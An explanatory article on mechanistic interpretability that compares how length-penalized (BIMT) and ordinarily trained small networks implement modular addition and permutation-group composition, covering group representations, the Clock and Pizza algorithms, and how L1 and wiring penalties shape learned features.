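# Circuits from length-penalized training and from ordinary training on modular addition and permutation groups

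## What are these tasks, and what would make two circuits the same algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and activity to try to identify the procedure it uses to reach its answers. Much of this work uses toy problems from algebra, because mathematicians already fully understand the right answers. Two such problems are modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face, and composing permutations, which means finding the single rearrangement equivalent to doing two in a row. Several research teams have trained small networks on these problems with ordinary training and reverse-engineered the results in detail.

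In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks on both problems with Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection according to its length. The resulting networks are so sparse that you can draw them and follow the wiring by eye. It is hard to tell whether the drawings show what other researchers found by long analysis, partly because "the same algorithm" can mean several things.

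### The two tasks

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, and 10 + 3 = 1. Liu and colleagues used p = 59. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which studied ordinarily trained networks, also used p = 59. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used p = 113. With p = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of them and kept the rest to test whether the network had found a rule or only memorized the answers.

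In the permutation task, the network receives two permutations a and b and has to predict their product ab, the result of doing b first and then a. Four objects have 24 permutations, which give 576 possible pairs, and five objects have 120, which give 14,400. Liu and colleagues used four objects. The most detailed studies of ordinarily trained networks, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024), used five and six. Comparing their circuits with those of Liu and colleagues therefore also means comparing networks trained on different permutation groups.

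In both tasks, the input tokens are arbitrary labels. The token for 7 doesn't indicate that 7 comes after 6, and each permutation of four objects is one of 24 labels. Any arithmetic structure in the trained network comes from training.

### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, an identity element must leave everything unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours of a clock form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and 9 as the inverse of 3. This group is cyclic because adding 1 repeatedly produces every element. The permutations of n objects form the symmetric group Sₙ. As Chughtai and colleagues point out, both tasks are instances of one task, predicting the product of two group elements. Unlike addition, composing permutations usually gives a different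 result when the order is reversed.

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same rule. On the clock, {0, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup. Adding 1 to each of its members gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three sets are its cosets. They divide the clock into three equal parts, and if you know which cosets a and b belong to, you know which one a + b belongs to.

A subgroup's cosets all have the same size, so the size of the subgroup must divide the size of the group. Since 59 is prime, the numbers modulo 59 have no subgroups except {0} and the whole group, and a network has no useful exact cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, therefore define "approximate cosets", which are runs of numbers that lie close together when one walks around the circle in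 steps of a suitable size.

Permutation groups have many exact cosets. Stander and colleagues give the example of the six permutations of four objects that leave the fourth object where it is. These form a subgroup H, a copy of S₃. Because the order of composition matters, H has two kinds of coset. A left coset aH contains every permutation that sends object 4 to one particular place. A right coset Ha contains every permutation that brings one particular object to place 4. There are four of each. The clock property fails here, because knowing where a and b each send object 4 does not in general tell you where ab sends it.

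The property does hold for the even permutations. Every permutation can be written as a sequence of swaps. Different sequences can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all odd or all even. The 12 even permutations of four objects form a subgroup, and its two cosets (the even and the odd permutations) combine as even and odd numbers do under addition.

### Representations, irreps and characters

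Neural networks mostly multiply by matrices, so it helps to write group elements as matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the clock, ρ(x) can be the matrix that rotates the plane by 30x degrees. Ten hours is 300° and three hours is 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same rotation as 30°, or one o'clock. For permutations of four objects, the obvious choice is the 4 × 4 matrix that shuffles four coordinates in the same way.

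An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that cannot be split into smaller blocks. The 4 × 4 shuffle splits because every shuffle leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. The direction of that vector forms one block, and the rest is a three-dimensional irrep called the standard irrep. Its matrices can be pictured as the 24 rotations and reflections of a regular tetrahedron, which permute the four corners. A finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes in this way is called a ρ-set. S₄ has five irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the squares of these dimensions add up to 24, the size of the group, by a standard theorem. The two one-dimensional irreps are the trivial irrep, which sends every permutation to 1, and the sign irrep, which sends even permutations to +1 and odd ones to −1.

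The character χ(g) of a representation is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For a shuffle matrix, the trace counts the objects that stay in place. The standard irrep's character is that count minus one, which is 3 for the identity, 1 for a single swap, 0 for a cycle of three objects and −1 for a permutation that moves everything. The identity always has the largest character, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so scoring each candidate c by χ(abc⁻¹) gives the right answer the highest score. Other candidates tie with it unless the irrep is faithful, meaning that it gives different elements different matrices. The sign irrep is not faithful, and by itself would leave 12 of the 24 candidates tied for the highest score.

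For the numbers modulo p, the irreps are the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis. The derivation is short. Any number x is a sum of x ones, so if R is the matrix for 1, the matrix for x must be Rˣ. Going all the way round the circle changes nothing, hence Rᵖ is the identity matrix. Over the complex numbers, a matrix with this property splits into 1 × 1 blocks, each of the form exp(2πik/p) for some whole number k. With real matrices, the blocks for k and −k combine into a single rotation by the angle 2πk/p. The matrix for x is then

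ρₖ(x) = [ cos(2πkx/p)  −sin(2πkx/p) ; sin(2πkx/p)  cos(2πkx/p) ],

and its entries are the Fourier features of x at frequency k. The familiar formula cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v is one entry of the equation ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On these grounds Chughtai and colleagues treat the trigonometric account that Nanda and colleagues gave of modular addition as a special case of an account in terms of irreps.

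For p = 59 the distinct frequencies run from 1 to 29, since k and 59 − k give the same rotation in opposite directions. Two functions for each frequency, plus a constant, make 59 functions, exactly enough to build any function of a number modulo 59. Because 59 is prime, all 29 irreps are faithful, and relabelling the numbers turns any of them into any other, so the frequencies are algebraically equivalent.

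### Inside the networks

The first layer of each network is an embedding, a learned list of numbers for every token. Liu and colleagues used 32 numbers per token, while Nanda and colleagues used 128. A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In most of the ordinarily trained networks this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but a layer of them can generally only approximate the product of two arbitrary inputs. The final layer gives every candidate answer a score, called its logit, and the network's prediction is the candidate with the highest logit. A feature is a quantity that a layer's activity encodes, such as cos(2πka/p). A circuit is a set of neurons, with the weights between them, that together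 perform an identifiable part of the computation.

Networks trained on these tasks often show grokking, a long delay between memorizing the training examples and generalizing to new ones. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Inside the network, a general circuit developed gradually alongside the memorized answers. Held-out accuracy jumped when weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorized part. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization.

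It would therefore be a mistake to think of the ordinarily trained networks as unregularized. Nearly all the ones that matter for this comparison had a penalty of their own:

| Work | Task | Main networks | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Addition mod 59; S₄ | Two hidden layers | Absolute size times connection length |
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition mod 113 | One-layer transformer | Weight decay, strength 1 |
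| Zhong and colleagues | Addition mod 59 | One-layer transformers | Weight decay, strength 2 |
| McCracken and colleagues | Addition, many moduli | One to four layers, with and without attention | Squared size |
| Chughtai and colleagues | S₅ and six other groups | One hidden layer; one-layer transformer | Weight decay, strength 1 |
| Stander and colleagues | S₅ and S₆ | One hidden layer | Weight decay, strength 1 |

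(A transformer has an extra step, attention, in which the network computes from its input how much weight to give each token.)

The comparison is therefore between two kinds of penalty. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so small weights barely change. A penalty on absolute size shrinks all weights at the same rate and drives many to zero. It also favours putting a feature in one place, which weight decay does not. For example, one weight of 1 and two weights of about 0.71 have the same total squared size, but their total absolute sizes are 1 and 1.41. The architectures differ as well, so a difference between two circuits in the table may not come from the penalty.

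### Four levels of sameness

Two networks that solve the same task can agree at any of these levels:

1. Answers. For every pair (a, b) they give the top score to the same c.
2. Logits. Their scores are the same function of a, b and c, apart from overall scale and a constant added to all the scores for one input.
3. Features. Their hidden activity encodes the same quantities, up to a linear change of coordinates.
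4. Nonlinear step. They use the same operation to combine the features of a with those of b.

Matching answers are weak evidence that two circuits use the same algorithm, because a lookup table with 3,481 entries would give the same answers. Liu and colleagues report 100% accuracy on both tasks with and without BIMT, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the circuits.

Matching logits is a much stricter test, since for p = 59 there are 59³ = 205,379 of them, and they can differ between networks that give identical answers. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b and produces logits of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The Pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle and produces the same logits multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. Both expressions are largest when c = a + b modulo p.

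Matching logits still don't prove that two networks use the same algorithm, so one also has to look inside them. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on permutation groups and found that the logits correlated with characters, which they took as one sign that the networks were multiplying representation matrices. Stander and colleagues repeated the set-up and saw the same correlation, but traced it to the networks in effect counting the cosets that ab and c share. They also proved that, for the kinds of coset they observed, such a count itself correlates with the character.

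Comparisons of features can allow a linear change of coordinates because each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can absorb any reversible linear mixing. For example, a network that holds a rotated version of a number's cosine and sine has lost no information. There is some evidence that linear similarity tracks the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, and made 100 network variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They then scored how hard it was to tell procedures apart by linear similarity alone, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The four procedures based on sorting averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the two based on counting. The choice of layer also matters, because Clock and Pizza networks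 start from the same circular embeddings, and a comparison made only there would not distinguish them.

According to Zhong and colleagues, the Clock and the Pizza differ at the nonlinear step, where the Clock has to multiply features of a by features of b, while the Pizza needs only an absolute value. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that this makes them two algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded one trained network of each type from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the hidden neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled the same disc. They conclude that both networks run the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues had similarly argued that an abstract algorithm stays the same when its implementation changes, as breadth-first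 search does however the program stores its list.

The dispute is partly empirical, over whether trained networks ever actually run the Clock. It is also about how much detail a description should keep, which no experiment can settle. Sun and Toneva make the same point formally. They define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction and show that defining equivalence without one leads to pathological results.

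A strict standard seems right for BIMT, because the method's appeal is that people can read the mechanism from a drawing of the network. A length-penalized network shows the same algorithm made legible if it agrees with an ordinarily trained one at all four levels and its features also line up with single neurons. A network with tidy features and a different nonlinear step would be easy to read but would implement a different algorithm.

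The standard needs to allow two networks to use different irreps. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in their random seed, and the networks learned different irreps and different numbers of them. If the standard required identical irreps, two ordinarily trained networks would often not count as running the same algorithm. It can reasonably require that the same formulas hold for whichever frequencies or irreps each network learned. No stricter test is possible between S₄ and S₅, since the two groups do not have the same irreps.

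## How does a penalty on connection length change what a network learns?

A long nerve fibre uses energy and takes up space in a brain, and signals take longer to travel along it. The loss of an ordinary artificial network doesn't depend on where its neurons are imagined to be, so it doesn't penalize long connections. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their remedy comes from evolutionary biology. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, simulated the evolution of small networks and found that penalizing connections made them more modular. BIMT applies a similar penalty during gradient descent.

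### The method step by step

BIMT first gives every neuron a position. If layer i has nᵢ neurons, neuron j of that layer sits at

rᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) = (A·j/nᵢ, i·y*).

Each layer is a row of width A, and neighbouring rows are y* apart. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two ends plus the vertical distance:

dᵢⱼₖ = |xᵢ₋₁,ⱼ − xᵢₖ| + y*.

For both algebra tasks A was 2 and y* was 0.5, so lengths run from 0.5 for a vertical connection to almost 2.5 for one that crosses the whole row. (The preprint's formula multiplies the horizontal distance by A a second time. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues drop the extra factor.)

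The cost of the wiring is the sum, over all connections, of length times absolute weight. Each bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its input, counts as a connection of length y*:

ℓ_w = Σ dᵢⱼₖ |wᵢⱼₖ|,  ℓ_b = Σ y* |bᵢⱼ|.

Training then minimizes the prediction loss plus λ times this cost:

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(ℓ_w + ℓ_b).

Here ℓ_pred is the standard cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer more probability, and λ sets the weight of the wiring penalty relative to that loss. If A is zero, all the neurons in a row have the same position, every connection has length y*, and the wiring penalty becomes a plain L1 penalty of strength λy*.

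Under this formula, the penalty pulls each weight towards zero at the rate λd, however small the weight is. A connection therefore persists only if increasing its weight from near zero would lower the prediction loss faster than λd. With the settings above, this threshold is about five times as high for the longest connections as for the shortest.

Gradient descent changes weights gradually, which makes it bad at moving neurons. To move a useful neuron to a better place, it would have to dismantle the old connections and build new ones, and predictions would get worse along the way. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, which applies BIMT to recurrent networks, point out that a network that already performs well with long connections would mostly keep them. BIMT therefore pauses every S steps to try swapping neurons. It scores each neuron by the total absolute weight of its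 incoming and outgoing connections,

sᵢⱼ = Σₚ |wᵢ,ₚⱼ| + Σₘ |wᵢ₊₁,ⱼₘ|,

and takes the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. For each of these, it finds the exchange with another neuron in the same layer that would reduce ℓ_w most, and makes the exchange if there is any reduction. Input and output neurons can move too. Limiting the search to k neurons keeps it affordable, because trying every possible ordering of a layer would take far too long.

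| Symbol | What it controls | Value for both algebra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Price of wiring | 0.1 for 5,000 steps, 1 for 10,000, 0.1 for 5,000 |
| A | Width of a row | 2 |
| y* | Distance between rows | 0.5 |
| k | Neurons per layer considered for swaps | 30 |
| S | Steps between rounds of swaps | 200 |

The strong penalty in the middle phase of the schedule should remove most connections. An L1 penalty also shrinks useful weights, so the weaker penalty in the last phase probably lets the remaining weights grow back to the sizes needed for good predictions.

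### Swaps do not change the function

A hidden layer passes on the sum Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are neuron j's incoming weights and bias, aⱼ its outgoing weights and σ the nonlinear function. Reordering the neurons along with their weights and biases only reorders the terms of this sum. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this among the standard changes to a network's weights that don't change the function it computes. Immediately after two neurons swap places, the network produces the same logits using the same features and the same nonlinear step.

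Swaps can still affect the algorithm through later training. A swap changes the lengths of the neuron's connections, and so how strongly the penalty shrinks each one. For example, a connection that was about to disappear may survive because the swap made it shorter. The final circuit could then differ from the one the network would have learned without swaps.

Rotating the embedding also leaves the function the same. The embedding feeds straight into a layer of weights, with no nonlinear function in between, so one can rotate the 32 coordinates of every token and rotate the first-layer weights to compensate. The penalties respond differently to the two kinds of change:

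| Change | Weight decay | Plain L1 | L1 times length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Same cost | Same cost | Usually a different cost |
| Rotating the embedding | Same cost | Usually a different cost | Usually a different cost |

Weight decay depends on squared lengths, which rotations preserve. Rotations generally change a sum of absolute values, but *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes that permutations do not.

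### Why rings line up with neurons

Suppose a network represents each number a by a point on a circle of radius r, at the angle θ = 2πka/59. The squared size of every token is r², whatever plane the circle lies in, so weight decay does not favor one plane over another.

The L1 size does depend on the plane the circle lies in. If the plane is aligned with two neurons, a token's coordinates are r cos θ and r sin θ. The averages of |cos θ| and |sin θ| around a circle are both 2/π, so the mean L1 size per token is 4r/π, or about 1.27r. In a randomly oriented plane, the length r is spread across all 32 coordinates. Their absolute values average about 0.142r and add up to about 4.5r, more than three times the L1 size of the aligned circle.

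The L1 penalty is smallest when the circle lies in the plane of two neurons' axes. For a circle of radius r, coordinate i traces a wave of amplitude rρᵢ, where each ρᵢ is between 0 and 1 and the squares of the ρᵢ add up to 2. The mean L1 size is (2/π)r times the sum of the ρᵢ. Each ρᵢ is at least as large as its square, so the sum is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when two of the ρᵢ are 1 and the rest are 0. Rotating the circle within its plane barely changes the penalty, so the penalty doesn't determine where on the circle the number 0 goes.

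The first-layer weights that read the circle incur a smaller penalty in the same way, since they need to read two coordinates per token instead of 32. Liu and colleagues found that the rings in their network lined up with single neurons. They suggest the same cause, noting that the embeddings also have an L1 penalty, although the formula for ℓ_w leaves the embeddings out. Rotated features count as the same set under the standard set out earlier, so aligned rings make a network easier to interpret but are not evidence of a new algorithm.

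The optimizer may also contribute. Liu and colleagues used Adam, which scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. In an experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a general rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size but made no difference to plain gradient descent. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute features that line up with coordinates in transformers to Adam. The L1 penalty is probably enough to explain the rings, but confirming this would require examining a network trained with Adam and no L1 penalty.

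### How the same pressure could select different features

Some experiments suggest that changing the penalty does more than rotate a fixed solution. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network to add modulo 97 on 40% of the pairs, and it generalized with an L1 penalty as well as with a squared one. Under the L1 penalty, the total squared size of the weights rose even as the network generalized, whereas weight decay pushes it down. Transformers may respond differently, since *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking with L1. These results don't show which circuits the networks learned, but one can work out on paper which solutions an L1 penalty favors.

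It makes duplicate neurons expensive. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves its contribution the same, so training can settle on whichever balance costs least. For a neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, the lowest possible squared cost is 2|wa|, and the lowest possible L1 cost is 2√|wa|. Now replace the neuron with two copies that each contribute half as much. The squared cost stays the same, but the L1 cost rises by 41%. (The calculation is exact for ReLU and only approximate for smoother functions such as SiLU, which Liu and colleagues used in their regression networks.)

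A penalty on connection length could affect the network's nonlinear step. Approximating the Clock algorithm's product well takes many ReLU neurons, while the Pizza algorithm's absolute value takes only two. A penalty that increases with each extra neuron might therefore lead training towards something like the Pizza algorithm, even if the embedding still consists of ordinary circles.

The effect on the number of frequencies is harder to predict. If several circles of equal radius share a fixed total squared size, the weight decay penalty is the same however many there are, but the L1 penalty grows with the square root of their number, so it is twice as large for four circles as for one. But a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With logits of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), the best wrong answer scores 0.994 when the right one scores 1, and the network would need very large weights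 to turn that gap into a confident prediction. Several frequencies can separate the answers better with smaller weights, because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from one frequency to another.

Other measures of weight size give different results. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) considers a penalty on the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. It proves that the networks that best separate right from wrong answers, relative to their size by this measure, have one frequency per neuron but use every frequency across the network. Finding few frequencies in a length-penalized network also would not show that the L1 penalty was responsible. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that weight decay also prunes each neuron towards a single frequency, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*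 reports similarly sparse frequencies in networks that generalized without any weight decay.

An L1 penalty also favours features that are zero for most inputs. Take two features of S₄ with the same total squared size, one equal to ±1 times a constant on all 24 permutations and the other nonzero on only six. The L1 cost of the second is half that of the first. What such zeros would imply depends on the group:

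- For permutations, they may be only a change of coordinates. A neuron that is active on the six permutations that send object 4 to a particular place, and zero on the other 18, computes one entry of the 4 × 4 shuffle matrix. That entry is a combination of a constant and the features of the standard irrep.
- For addition modulo 59, they would be a sign of different features. A neuron that combines a constant with the sine and cosine of one frequency can be zero for at most two of the 59 numbers. Because 59 is prime, a neuron that mixes m frequencies can be zero for at most 2m, so to ignore 30 numbers it would have to mix at least 15 of the 29 frequencies.

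### What length adds to plain L1

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested swaps and the length penalty, separately and together, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For a circuit that detects closed loops, sparsity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.955 with plain L1, 0.963 with L1 and swaps, 0.982 with L1 and length, and 0.986 with all three. Most of the gain came from length. But penalizing length also makes the penalty stronger overall. In the layout for modular addition, the average connection length is about 1.17, compared with 0.5 when A is zero, so at the same λ the penalty on a typical weight is more than twice as large. Some of the extra sparsity may come from this stronger penalty rather than from where the neurons are.

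Liu, Khona and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing how BIMT and plain L1 trade off error against sparsity. When they arranged the hidden neurons in a line, the two methods achieved similar trade-offs, but only BIMT placed neurons with similar functions together. This fits the view that penalizing length mostly rearranges circuits that plain L1 would also find. Clune and colleagues also got similar results when their penalty only counted connections.

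The length penalty seems most likely to change the features themselves in the output layer. A neuron that carries a cosine has to connect to nearly all 59 answers, spread across the whole row. Its connections average about 1 in length if it sits in the middle and 1.5 if it sits at an edge. A neuron that supports only ten neighbouring answers could sit beside them, with an average length of about 0.6, and swaps can reorder the answers to make a useful group of ten adjacent. The penalty could therefore favour neurons that respond to blocks of answers, like the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues, over neurons that carry pure cosines. To test this, one could train networks with A = 0 and A = 2, adjust λ so that the average connection is penalized equally in both, and compare the frequencies in their output weights.

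## How do ordinarily trained networks add modulo a prime?

Judging whether a length penalty changes the algorithm requires knowing what networks do without it. For modular addition, researchers largely agree on how the computation begins and ends. The networks they have studied most closely start by placing the numbers on a few circles, one per frequency, and end with logits made of cosines. Researchers disagree about the middle, where the network combines a with b.

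Below, w stands for 2πk/p, so the number a sits at the angle wa on the circle with frequency k.

### The Clock

The Clock algorithm adds angles. Nanda and colleagues first described it in trained networks, under the name Fourier multiplication. It has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these features to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
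   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights for each candidate c hold cos(wc) and sin(wc). Applying them to the results of step 2 gives
   cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so the logit of c is Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where Aₖ is the strength of frequency k.

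Every cosine in the last sum peaks at the right answer, while at wrong answers the cosines mostly cancel. For p = 59, a single frequency separates the right answer from the best wrong one by only 0.006. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44 at equal strength, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong one scores 1.94, a margin of 1.06.

The multiplication is the difficult step because a layer of weights can add a feature of a to a feature of b but cannot multiply them. Attention can, since its weights and the vectors they multiply both depend on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues regard this multiplication as crucial to the Clock.

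Nanda and colleagues' main network was a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons, for p = 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably large in its embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the hidden neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden activity. The formula in step 4, with five fitted strengths, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

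They then removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions of hidden activity halved the loss, and deleting those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for a uniform guess among 113 answers.

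These experiments show that the network relies on five frequencies and has computed the cosine and sine of the summed angle by the time it produces its logits. They are weaker evidence about how it multiplies sines and cosines. Two of the four attention heads approximated such products, and 433 of the 512 hidden neurons fitted a formula containing them. But applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves also produces products, so the neurons' fit doesn't show that attention did the multiplying.

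### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that the network could not multiply through attention. It could only add the two embeddings before the ReLU layer, but it still learned the task perfectly.

Adding or averaging two points on a circle gives a point inside it:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On a 12-hour clock with angles measured from 12, the numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the same direction but close to the rim, and the midpoint of 8 and 5 lies on the opposite side, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either direction gives 30°, which is one o'clock. Each possible answer has its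 own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

The network therefore has to double an angle while ignoring which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is close to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The output weights then work as in the Clock, and the contribution of one frequency to the logit of c is

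|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so their sums, 8 and 10, can't be told apart from the midpoint alone. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for p = 59 the factor still falls to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite.

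Using several circles helps because different pairs are nearly opposite on different circles. For example, numbers that differ by 2 almost cancel at frequency 44 but keep 95% of their strength at frequency 3. Zhong and colleagues also found that each main circle had a companion with twice its frequency. The midpoint on the companion circle points along the angle w(a + b), or directly away from it, so the companion contributes −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), with no absolute value. This contribution supports the right answer most strongly when a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle.

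### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, one with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention. They devised two measures to distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logit for an output c responds to the same small change in the embedding of a or of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. A Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical. In a Clock, the gradient for each input depends on the other input. The Clock formula implies a similarity of cos(w(a − b)) at each frequency, which averages zero over all pairs.

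Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the logit, as in a Pizza, while a value near 1 means that the difference has almost no effect on it.

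| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first three circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

The first network behaves like a Pizza on both measures. The second clearly isn't a Pizza, but its gradient symmetricity is also well above zero, the value for an ideal Clock.

The last row comes from a third test, circle isolation, which replaces the embedding with its projection onto one or more circles and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, the fixed-attention network scored 32.8%, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues report 99.7% for the three main circles without their companions, without explaining the difference from 91.4%. On the isolated circles, the Pizza formula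 explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weak evidence for the Clock formula, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is always positive or zero, and by the same measure the Clock formula would explain about 80% of a perfect Pizza's logits.

"The Clock and the Pizza" blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to test what determines which of the two algorithms a network learns. Networks with mostly fixed attention looked like Pizzas, and those with mostly ordinary attention looked like Clocks. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to look like Clocks, and one network of width 1,024 looked like a Pizza even with fully ordinary attention. Some networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

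### Networks without clean circles

All of this applies to a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They tested for circles by measuring how much of each of the embedding's first four principal components, the directions in which the tokens vary most, a single wave accounts for. Among runs with perfect validation accuracy, 34% of one-layer transformers passed their 99.5% threshold, as did 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. In the rest, the tokens could form a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. In their appendix, Zhong and colleagues leave the algorithms behind these shapes for future study.

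A network can fail the test and still have Fourier features. For example, a principal component that mixes two frequencies equally scores only 50%, even though it consists entirely of waves. McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to hidden neurons instead of principal components, across a wide range of training settings. In the great majority of one-layer networks, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b described a neuron well. Many of the non-circular networks may therefore use Fourier features in a less tidy arrangement, but nobody seems to have checked this on the networks that failed the test.

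### Numerical integration in the ReLU layer

The Pizza formula describes the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues checked the layer's behaviour by running it on every input, but this doesn't explain why hundreds of neurons with different weights add up to a clean cosine. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for transformers with fixed attention and p = 59.

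Each hidden neuron in their networks has a main frequency and a phase φ, which is the position on the circle where its wave starts. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's activity is ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]. Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

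∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating integrals. The version of the Pizza built from |x| − |y| follows the same rule. Its four absolute values take eight ReLU neurons, whose phases are 45° apart and whose output phases are twice their input phases. It is the same integral estimated from eight points.

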